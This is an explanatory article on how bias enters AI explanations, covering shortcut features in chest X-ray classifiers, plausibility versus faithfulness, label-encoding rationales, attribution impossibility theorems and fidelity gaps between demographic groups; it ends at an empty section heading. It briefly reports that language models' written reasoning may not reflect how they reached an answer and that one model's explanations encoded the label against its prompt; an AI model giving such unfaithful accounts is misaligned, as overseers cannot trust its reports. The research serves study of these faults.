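# Bias in AI explanations and its effects on what models learn and how people judge them

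## What explanations are and where bias can enter them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Researchers use the word "explanation" for several kinds of account, including a coloured map laid over an image, a list of influential words, a rule or a paragraph of text. People need explanations because nobody can tell why a neural network produced an output by reading its parameters; an ordinary network for X-rays has about seven million. Engineers use explanations to find faults in a model, and some also train the model on corrected explanations. Doctors, judges and loan officers may read them to decide whether to follow a prediction. A misleading explanation can therefore do harm by affecting what the model learns or what its users believe.

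### A classifier that reads the hospital's marker

One radiology study illustrates most of the ideas in this section. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

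The likely reason is that pneumonia was much more common on the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than on the NIH scans (1.2%). As a result, more than nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the scans without pneumonia came from the NIH. The published version of the study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reports that ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using any information about the lungs, scores 0.861. A network can use this rule if it can tell the hospitals apart, and a separate network trained only to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH scans. Heat maps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image.

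The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. Chest imaging has others. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many of the positive scans show one, and a network can learn to look for the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found that the AUC for collapsed lung was 0.940 on scans with a drain and 0.770 on scans without one, which come from the patients who still need the diagnosis.

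It is less certain whether the pneumonia network itself used the token, because the heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested COVID-19 networks more directly by swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

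The "scan classifier" below is a simplified composite of these systems. It scores chest scans for pneumonia and relies on a token that only the hospital with many pneumonia patients uses.

### Attributions, rationales and reasoning traces

An attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the model's output. A saliency map shows these scores over an image. The simplest way to make one is occlusion, which *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applied to lung cancer screening. Occlusion covers one patch of the scan, runs the model again, and records how much the malignancy score changes, then repeats this across the whole image. For the scan classifier, covering the token would change the pneumonia score, so the map would highlight that corner.

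Occlusion is slow, and many studies use a method called Grad-CAM instead. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out what it computes for a common design, in which the network averages its last layer of features over the image and then takes a weighted sum. That last layer is a grid of $H \times W$ cells. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the strength of feature $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, and $w_k$ the weight of that feature for pneumonia. The map is

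$$M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$$

and Grad-CAM displays its positive part. Added up over all the cells, $M$ equals $HW(z-b)$, where $z$ is the pneumonia score and $b$ a constant. So the full map is the score itself, spread out over the picture. It shows where the network's evidence sits and adds no independent check on whether that evidence is any good.

LIME and SHAP are two other common methods. LIME hides random groups of pixels many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the parts of the input.

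Bias can also enter through how an explanation is displayed. The token stood out in the hospital study partly because the researchers had adjusted the pictures to show only the most influential regions. Before that adjustment, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 grid cells on an average NIH scan, so it did not need the token. Someone who saw only the adjusted picture might well conclude that covering the token would fix the problem.

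A human rationale is the part of an input that a person marks as the proper reason for a label. On a scan, this is usually an outline around the diseased area. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long et al., 2026) collected something close to this from 501 radiologists and trainees, who talked through each scan while using the cursor to trace the regions they were describing. The overlap between two readers' regions (the area both marked, divided by the area either marked) averaged 0.60. Agreement on whether a scan showed collapsed lung was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For pneumonia it was 0.30, so an explanation of that label has no single human answer to match.

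Language models supply a different kind of explanation called a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that the model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a chest X-ray model whose text follows a radiologist's systematic search, including doubts and alternative diagnoses. A scan classifier rebuilt this way could write a convincing paragraph about a hazy right lung and still base its answer on the token. Earlier work reviewed in *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) found that written reasoning need not represent the process behind the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers alter the text and see if the answer changes.

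### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reason people expect or have marked. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes researchers for repeatedly conflating the two and points out that an explanation can have either without the other.

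Suppose the scan classifier reports pneumonia because of the token. A map that highlights the token is faithful to the model, though it looks absurd to a radiologist. If the map highlighted the lower right lung instead, it would look sensible but be wrong about the model. The first map is far more useful to the hospital because it exposes the fault. An engineer can easily produce the second kind by training a separate generator to imitate radiologists' explanations, but nothing then ties the generator's output to the classifier.

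An explanation can also look right and depend on what the model learned even when the prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly their maps concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so an even spread gives 1. For one of their two networks, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three test sites, for both correct and wrong findings. The maps did depend on what the network had learned, since scrambling its last layer produced maps that were almost unrelated to the old ones. But a confident false alarm usually rests on something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map highlights that area. At the training hospital, the measure separated right findings from wrong ones no better than chance. At two hospitals in Hanoi it helped somewhat, though less than the model's own confidence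 did. The measure is coarse, because attribution to the wrong part of the chest still raises a map's score.

Plausibility is the easier property to measure. Researchers compute how much a map overlaps with a human rationale, or ask people what they think of the explanation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a survey of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that evaluated their methods quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion.

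There is no known correct answer against which to check an explanation's faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each of which rests on an assumption. Some require that two models that always make the same decisions receive the same explanation. Others require similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Erasure tests delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and check whether the output changes, which assumes that the parts contribute independently. That assumption can fail for the scan classifier. If the rest of the image also reveals the hospital, deleting the token may leave the score unchanged, and a perfectly accurate map of the token's influence would then fail the test.

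### Four meanings of "bias"

A paper on bias in explanations may be about any of four things.

Bias may mean a systematic error in the explanation method. If a map's grid is so coarse that small objects at the edge of the film, such as a token, blur into their surroundings, the map will understate the token's influence on every scan. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes something similar. Grad-CAM maps of one model consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, while finer-grained gradient maps of the same model also highlighted monitor wiring, tubes and annotations.

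Bias may mean a shortcut, which many authors discuss as dataset bias. In this case the fault is in what the model learned, and the explanation method can be working correctly.

Bias can also mean unfair treatment of a social group. *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) attributes both discrimination and poor performance to biased datasets, which is one reason the word is used for both. The two can coincide. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, including at new hospitals, so if more men than women in the training data have the disease, sex itself can become a shortcut for predicting it. Explanations can conceal the unfairness. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani used explanations to make an unfair model for bail decisions look acceptable,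 and 47 law students trusted it more as a result.

The last meaning of bias is a systematic error in human judgement. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) covers twenty such errors that might distort how people read even simple rule-based models. It draws them from psychology and notes that they still needed to be tested in machine learning. Systematic reviews have since gathered some of those experiments. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes, is particularly important. For example, a radiologist who already suspects pneumonia may accept an explanation that highlights the lung without examining it further.

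### From model to reader and back

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, treat explaining as a process with three requirements. The model must predict accurately, the explainer must represent the model faithfully and meet the reader's needs, and the reader must understand the explanation and use it properly. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, cover systems in which the reader corrects the explanation and the correction changes the model. An early example, EluciDebug, showed people which words it used to tell work emails from personal ones and let them adjust each word's weight. Later systems add corrected examples to the training data or a penalty to the training objective.

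In the scan classifier, bias first enters through the training scans, in which the token is associated with pneumonia. Unfair patterns in the data would enter the same way. The explanation method may then blur the token so much that the radiologist can't see it. In that case she sees nothing to correct, and a map over the lung may even seem to confirm a false alarm. If the token is visible, she may still mistake it for a software glitch.

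Suppose the radiologist strikes out the corner of the image in the explanation. Her feedback is a human rationale, and another radiologist might well have given a different one for pneumonia. The engineer uses it to penalise attribution to the corner, which is called explanation-guided training, but the retrained network may still recognise the hospital from other parts of the image. Explanatory interactive learning repeats this cycle, so an error at one stage can pass into the next round.

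Bias can also enter more slowly, through a feedback loop in the research community. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations, which aim for the greatest possible fidelity, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user. When people score explanations, methods that match their expectations tend to score higher. Journals publish those methods and other researchers copy them, so errors in human judgement gradually become built into the methods. Herman argued this without data, but the argument is hard to dismiss because plausibility is a popular criterion for judging explanations.

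### What proofs, training experiments and user studies can show

A proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and it often shows only that something can happen. The Grad-CAM identity is exact for networks with the right final layers but doesn't cover other networks. Counter-examples are common in this field. Wiegreffe and Pinter, for instance, trained models that mimicked another model's predictions but gave different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg think such refutations are too easy to produce. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and a single failure doesn't show how often that happens in practice. They would prefer a graded measure of when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

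A training experiment shows what a model does under conditions that the researcher sets. To test whether uneven disease rates lead a network to use the hospital a scan came from as a cue for pneumonia, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the split ranged from 5% at both hospitals to 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other. As pneumonia became more concentrated at Mount Sinai, the AUC on scans from the two training hospitals rose from 0.739 to 0.899, while the AUC on scans from Indiana, which was not in the training data, fell from 0.732 to 0.641. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused these changes, though only for one network design and one pair of hospitals. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia and the interval around 0.641 runs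 from 0.552 to 0.730.

User studies show what people do in a set task, but they are poor evidence about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a heat map that highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, although the maps contain no information about how the classifier works. Tests of a model are also poor evidence about how people will use its explanations. Chapagai and colleagues ran no study with readers, and they say their results cannot show how radiologists would use heat maps at a new hospital.

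## Formal results on how explanation methods create or hide bias

### Why a small explanation loss can leave the shortcut in place

Suppose an engineer wants the scan classifier to ignore the hospital's token. She measures how strongly the pneumonia output responds to the token and adds that response to the training objective as a penalty, called an explanation loss. A model can have a low explanation loss and still use the token, which can be shown with a function of one variable.

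Let $x$ be 1 if the token is on the scan and 0 if it is not, and let the model's output be

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}}$$

She measures the response with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when $x$ changes by a tiny amount, which here is $20\,g(x)(1-g(x))$. The output is about 0.00005 at $x=0$ and about 0.99995 at $x=1$, so either $g(x)$ or $1-g(x)$ is nearly zero and the gradient is about 0.0009 at both points. If the loss squares the gradient, the result is less than one millionth. Yet adding the token to a scan moves the output by about 0.9999, from near-certain health to near-certain pneumonia. Almost all of this change happens between $x=0$ and $x=1$, where the gradient reaches 5, but no training scan has a value of $x$ in that range.

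The penalty can even increase the model's reliance on the token. With 4 in place of 20, the gradient at both values is about 0.42 and the token changes the output by only 0.76. Making the curve steeper therefore lowers the explanation loss while increasing the token's effect on the output.

Penalizing the gradient of the raw score, before the last step squeezes it into a probability, would catch this case, because the raw score is $20(x-0.5)$ and its gradient is 20 everywhere. But the same flattening can happen earlier in a network. If a hidden unit computes $g(x)$ and the raw score is $10g(x)-5$, the raw score's gradient is only about 0.009 at both values, although changing the token still changes the score by almost 10.

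*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gradient can always be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in that feature is small enough. Removing a token is a large change, and the gradient can fail to reflect its effect. Such failures led researchers to develop methods that compare the input with a distant baseline. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance. With "no token" as the baseline, it gives the token on a marked scan an attribution of 0.9999, which is correct in this case. Integrated Gradients has a different weakness, which the paper's main theorem describes.

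### How selective rationalisation creates a correlation

Selective rationalisation restricts what the predicting network receives, so it needs no penalty on attributions. Lei and colleagues introduced the basic design in 2016. For a system that classifies reviews as positive or negative, it works like this:

1. A selector network reads the whole review and marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop).
2. The system blanks out the dropped words.
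3. A predictor network classifies the review from the remaining fragment alone.
4. Training adjusts both networks together to make the predictions more accurate.

The training objective also includes two penalties that keep the fragment readable. If $M_t$ is the mark on word $t$, $l$ the number of words and $s$ the share of the text that the selector should keep, they are

$$\lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} M_t-s\right| + \lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}\left|M_t-M_{t-1}\right|$$

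The first term keeps the fragment near the target length and the second discourages scattered words. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their weight.

The design is appealing because the predictor never receives the dropped words, but this doesn't guarantee that the fragment is the real basis of the prediction. The selector processes the whole review, and its choice of words can carry information that the words themselves lack.

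Suppose every review contains a comma and half the reviews are positive. Commas then say nothing about sentiment, and the probability that a review with a comma is positive is 0.5. Now suppose the selector picks the comma in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{comma selected}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5} = 0.9$$

A predictor that outputs "positive" when it receives the comma and "negative" otherwise classifies 90% of reviews correctly. The explanation is faithful to the predictor because the predictor does rely on the comma, but anyone who takes the explanation as evidence about reviews will learn something false.

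Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace the problem to an approximation in earlier work. Researchers treated the pairs of fragment $Z$ and label $Y$ as samples from $P(Y,Z)$, but they come from $P(Y,Z\mid g)$, where $g$ is the selector. A fragment and a label can be independent in the first distribution and correlated in the second, and training can then strengthen the correlation. If the selector happens to pick the comma in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, the predictor does slightly better by leaning towards "positive" when it receives a comma. This rewards the selector for picking the comma more often in positive reviews, and the cycle repeats.

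A correlation created by the selector differs from an ordinary shortcut, which is already in the data. An earlier paper from the same group, *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives an example of an ordinary shortcut in beer reviews. A good brand tends to make beer that both tastes and smells good. If each link (from brand to taste, from brand to smell, and from smell to the smell label) holds with probability 0.9, a good taste predicts a positive smell label with probability 0.756. Comments on taste are therefore a shortcut for smell, and cleaning the data would help. In another of the group's examples, the selector picks a dash in every negative review and in no positive one. The dash then correlates with the label only because of the selection, so cleaning the data would not help.

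In a 2025 experiment that went beyond toy examples, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accurate predictions, so its fragments were in effect random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which indicates that they contained little sentiment. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests it had mostly memorised chance patterns. The experiment shows that a predictor can easily fit meaningless fragments, but it is weaker evidence that the selector and predictor develop a shared code.

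### Training against an attacker

The remedy in the 2025 paper adds a third network, an attacker, which also picks a fragment from each review but is trained to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a selected comma means "positive", the attacker can fool it by picking commas from negative reviews. The engineer then trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's fragments, so it learns that commas are uninformative. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks.

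Many reviews mix praise and complaint, so the attacker could pick a genuine compliment from a negative review. Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor would still learn to treat compliments as positive rather than as noise, because compliments are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case they are equally common, and the predictor receives a target of 1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. It then learns to output 0.75, which is less confident but still positive.

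They tested the method on six text datasets and two sets of graphs (networks of connected nodes). The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the selected material that people had marked with the share of the marked material that the selector found. For text, the selector kept about 10% of each review.

| Dataset | Basic design | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
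| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |
| BA2Motifs (graphs) | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| GOODMotif (graphs) | 43.2 | 44.6 |

The score rose on every dataset. It also rose by 0.9 to 7.6 points when the selector kept 20% or 30% of the beer reviews. But the text results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the scores vary from run to run. The graph results average five seeds, but the gains are no larger than the spread between runs of the basic design. When the researchers added the attacker to a stronger design called FR, some gains nearly vanished. For example, the score for hotel location rose only from 57.1 to 57.3.

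F1 also measures plausibility, since it compares the selection with human rationales. The attacker's success rate is a more direct test. On the beer reviews, this rate was very high against the basic design and fell to around 50%, the rate for random guessing, after the extra training.

Neither number is conclusive, because an attacker can succeed by picking a genuine compliment from a mixed review, and the extra training prepares the predictor for exactly this attack.

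### Explainers that encode the label

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found the same fault in tools built to explain data quickly. LIME and SHAP are slow because they run a model many times for every input. Tools such as L2X and INVASE instead train one selector network to pick the important features in a single pass. They train it jointly with a predictor, which makes them a form of selective rationalisation.

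When L2X selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. The pixel's position can convey the digit even though its value contains too little information to do so. The selector can classify the image and reveal one pixel position for a 0, another for a 1 and so on, so the predictor only has to learn which positions correspond to which digits.

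The selector that best optimizes the training objective provably picks at most one feature per input when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. When the label is uncertain, the selector can use different combinations of features to represent different probabilities.

EVAL-X is a test designed to detect the code. It trains a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being removed, so the choice of pixels carries no information about the digit. The evaluator then classifies each image from the pixels that the explainer selected. Accuracy for L2X fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. On chest X-rays, where about half the scans showed an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

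The proposed remedy, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs, so the predictor never learns a code. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked explanations from four methods on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time, but their rankings measure only how plausible the explanations looked.

A second proof in the same paper is more relevant to hidden bias. It concerns features that only determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for example, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, may determine whether a doctor should look at heart imaging or a chest X-ray. A selector trained jointly with the predictor can give it the heart imaging for one group of patients and the X-ray for the other. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives, so the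 optimal explanation leaves troponin out. Similarly, if a lender's model used income to assess men and savings to assess women, its explanations could list income or savings but omit sex.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition that covers these cases. Let $S$ be the set of selected features and $x_S$ their values. An explanation encodes if the fact that the explainer chose $S$ helps to predict the label even when $x_S$ is already known:

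$$P(Y\mid x_S,\ S\text{ selected}) \neq P(Y\mid x_S)$$

For the comma, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.5. An explanation that does not encode contains all the informative inputs used to produce it, so a reader can take it at face value.

Puli and colleagues also prove that three existing scores, including EVAL-X, do not reliably rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. Another of the three, ROAR, retrains a model on the selected features, and the new model can learn the code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates the problem in practice for EVAL-X. It builds explanations of film reviews by choosing words according to how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, without consulting the model in any other way. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, above the cutoff for flagging an explanation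 as encoded.

Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, which ranks the two kinds of explanation correctly in their analysis. They applied it to explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. According to the final version of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, these explanations encoded the label even though the prompt told the model to avoid this.

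### Explanations that leave out contrary evidence

Standard attribution methods can leak the label even without a jointly trained selector. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM compute attributions for one class at a time, and features that count against that class get low scores. A reader who sees only the top-scoring features therefore misses the evidence against that class.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that when a method uses the true label to choose features, the selected features can predict the label better on average than the whole input does. Their example is a discharge note that reads "pt denies chest pain". The patient's chance of returning to hospital might be 55% based on the full note, but appear to be 80% if "denies" is left out. A test that scores explanations by predictive power would then rank the misleading one higher.

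Using the model's predicted label removes this average advantage, because the explanation then depends only on the input. But it doesn't protect individual patients, since such an explanation can still provably make the predicted class look more likely than it is for some inputs. A doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes would miss the reassuring findings. The proposed alternative is to choose features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to what they are given the full input, so "denies" would stay in the explanation.

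### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts, instead of pixels or words, to explain its predictions. One network scores the input on concepts people understand, such as "hazy lung" or "enlarged heart", and a second network predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist can read the scores and correct one that looks wrong. But a score can contain more information than its name suggests.

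Suppose the scan classifier's "hazy lung" score is 0.80 for a hazy lung without the hospital's token and 0.90 with it. For a clear lung, the score is 0.10 without the token and 0.20 with it. A threshold of 0.5 labels every scan correctly, but the second network can still recover the token perfectly from the 0.10 difference. If the two networks train together and the token helps predict pneumonia, the training objective rewards encoding the token in the score.

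Corrections then become hard to interpret. If the radiologist changes a 0.90 to 0.10, she means to remove the haze, but she also switches the hidden token signal from "present" to "absent", so the diagnosis may change for either reason.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the signal in this example, but not all leakage, because the first network could still make mistakes about a concept more often on scans from one hospital. Another option is to train the second network on the true concept labels, so that it cannot learn what the small differences mean. REAL-X likewise keeps the predictor from adapting to the network that feeds it.

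### The impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues study attributions computed after training, for a model that nobody designed to encode anything. Their theorems address whether a person can use an attribution to work out how the model would respond if one feature changed. For example, an engineer might want to know whether the pneumonia score is sensitive to a watermark, or a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

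The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $\Phi_j$ the attribution of feature $j$, and $\mu$ the baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference input. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

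The result also assumes that the feature varies over a continuous range and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the person cares about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near $x$ and any number $\phi$, some model has that behaviour and receives the attribution $\phi$. A model with one feature shows why. Its SHAP value is its output at $x$ minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose $x$ is 0.1, the baseline is uniform from −1 to 1, and the person cares about values between −0.1 and 0.3. One model outputs 0 throughout that interval, while another rises steeply through it and crosses 0 at $x=0.1$. Both models can be changed outside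 the interval so that each has an average output of 0. Both then have a SHAP value of 0, although only the first is insensitive to the feature within the interval. If they are changed so that each average is −1 instead, both have a SHAP value of 1.

The main theorem follows. Suppose a person must decide from the attribution whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let specificity be the chance of correctly passing an insensitive model and sensitivity the chance of correctly flagging a sensitive one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Then

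$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 1. A zero attribution therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a watermark, and a positive attribution doesn't prove that increasing the feature would increase the output.

The theorem does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) or LIME, though these methods can fail for other reasons. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of linear models. The proof also leaves out features with only a few possible values, such as a token that is either present or absent. The theorem applies only to someone who relies on the attribution alone, and knowledge of the data or the training process could help.

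The most practical way around the theorem is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, but it may take many runs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten watermark pixels with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

A newer preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), considers strongly correlated features. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, one mainly on the token and the other on a border that the same hospital's scanner leaves. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put the token first for one and the border first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the pair unranked. The paper reports a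 four-line proof, checked by computer. In a fairness audit, sex might therefore rank above or below a correlated feature depending on which of several equally good models the auditor receives.

### How often trained models behave this way

None of these proofs shows how often the problem occurs. The selector proofs describe the best possible solution to a training objective, and real training often stops short of it. In theory, L2X and INVASE should never select a feature that only determines which others matter. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, while REAL-X selected it every time. The researchers attributed INVASE's selections to incomplete training. L2X selects a fixed number of features, and when that number is large enough, leaving this one out brings no benefit. Both tools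 still often missed a relevant feature.

The attribution theorem is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas a radiologist looks at regions, so these tests are weaker evidence of how well a heat map would expose something as large as a token.

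For the steep curve at the start, the mathematics does not settle whether engineers who train with an explanation loss end up with models that satisfy the loss but still rely on the shortcut. That depends on the network, the data and the penalty, and only training experiments can show how often it happens.

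## Tests of explanation methods for unequal accuracy and missed shortcuts

Researchers can test an explanation method on a trained model before anyone acts on the explanations or uses them to retrain the model. These tests can check whether the method describes the model less accurately for some groups of people than for others, and whether it fails to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They can also show how common these faults are in trained models, which the impossibility theorems do not establish.

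### Fidelity gaps between groups

Some methods explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one that imitates it. A lender might train a short decision tree to imitate a neural network, then read the tree to understand the network's decisions. The tree's fidelity is the share of applicants for whom it reaches the same decision as the network. Suppose that share is 95% for men and 75% for women, and half the applicants are women. Overall fidelity is a respectable 85%, but the tree is wrong about the network's decision five times as often for women as for men.

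Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps. For a group $g$ of $N_g$ people, where $B$ is the model to be explained (the "black box") and $E$ is the explanation model, the fidelity is

$$F_g=\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[E(x_i)=B(x_i)]$$

They computed how far the worst-served group falls below the overall figure, and the average difference between pairs of groups. On each of four datasets, they trained two black-box models, a logistic regression and a neural network, and used separate records to fit and test the explanations. The table gives the average difference between groups for LIME, in percentage points.

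| Prediction | Records | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar | 20,427 | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

For the neural network on the law school data, accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. The paper's introduction gives the largest gap between groups as 7%, which is close to LIME's largest gap in AUC (6.6 points) but well below the accuracy gaps in the table.

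On the income data, the explanations served men worse than women, which readers may not expect. The worse-served sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below the other sex. Both figures can hold only if the worse-served sex makes up about two thirds of the records, as men do in this dataset.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up to the model's exact output. This doesn't show that SHAP explains everyone equally well. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as designers often do to keep explanations short. They also tested two explanation models that approximate the whole black box, a decision tree and a sum of curves, one for each feature. Both had gaps of just over 7 points for the neural network on the law school data.

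A fidelity gap can also distort how fair the black box appears. Suppose a network approves 50% of men and 30% of women, while the tree that imitates it approves 45% and 40%. The tree shows a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors, which here are −5 and +10. Because signed errors can cancel, a large fidelity gap need not distort the overall picture. For the neural network on the income data, the sexes' signed errors under LIME differed by only 0.8 points, so LIME described the overall inequality almost correctly while misdescribing the decisions for many individual men. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also describes the more general risk that interpretability plots can look neutral while a model's decisions remain biased.

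Robust training narrowed some of the gaps. For LIME, the researchers fitted each simple model once, gave extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and fitted it again. When the black boxes were neural networks, this shrank the AUC gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. For the decision trees, they repeated records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size, but this did little on most datasets. Making the black box fairer had mixed effects. On the law school data, it cut the tree's accuracy gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the AUC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

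Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on such explanations, and estimated that fidelity gaps could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. The figures they used for how explanations sway people came from a study of a different task, so the simulation illustrates the possible harm but does not measure it.

### Later audits of group differences

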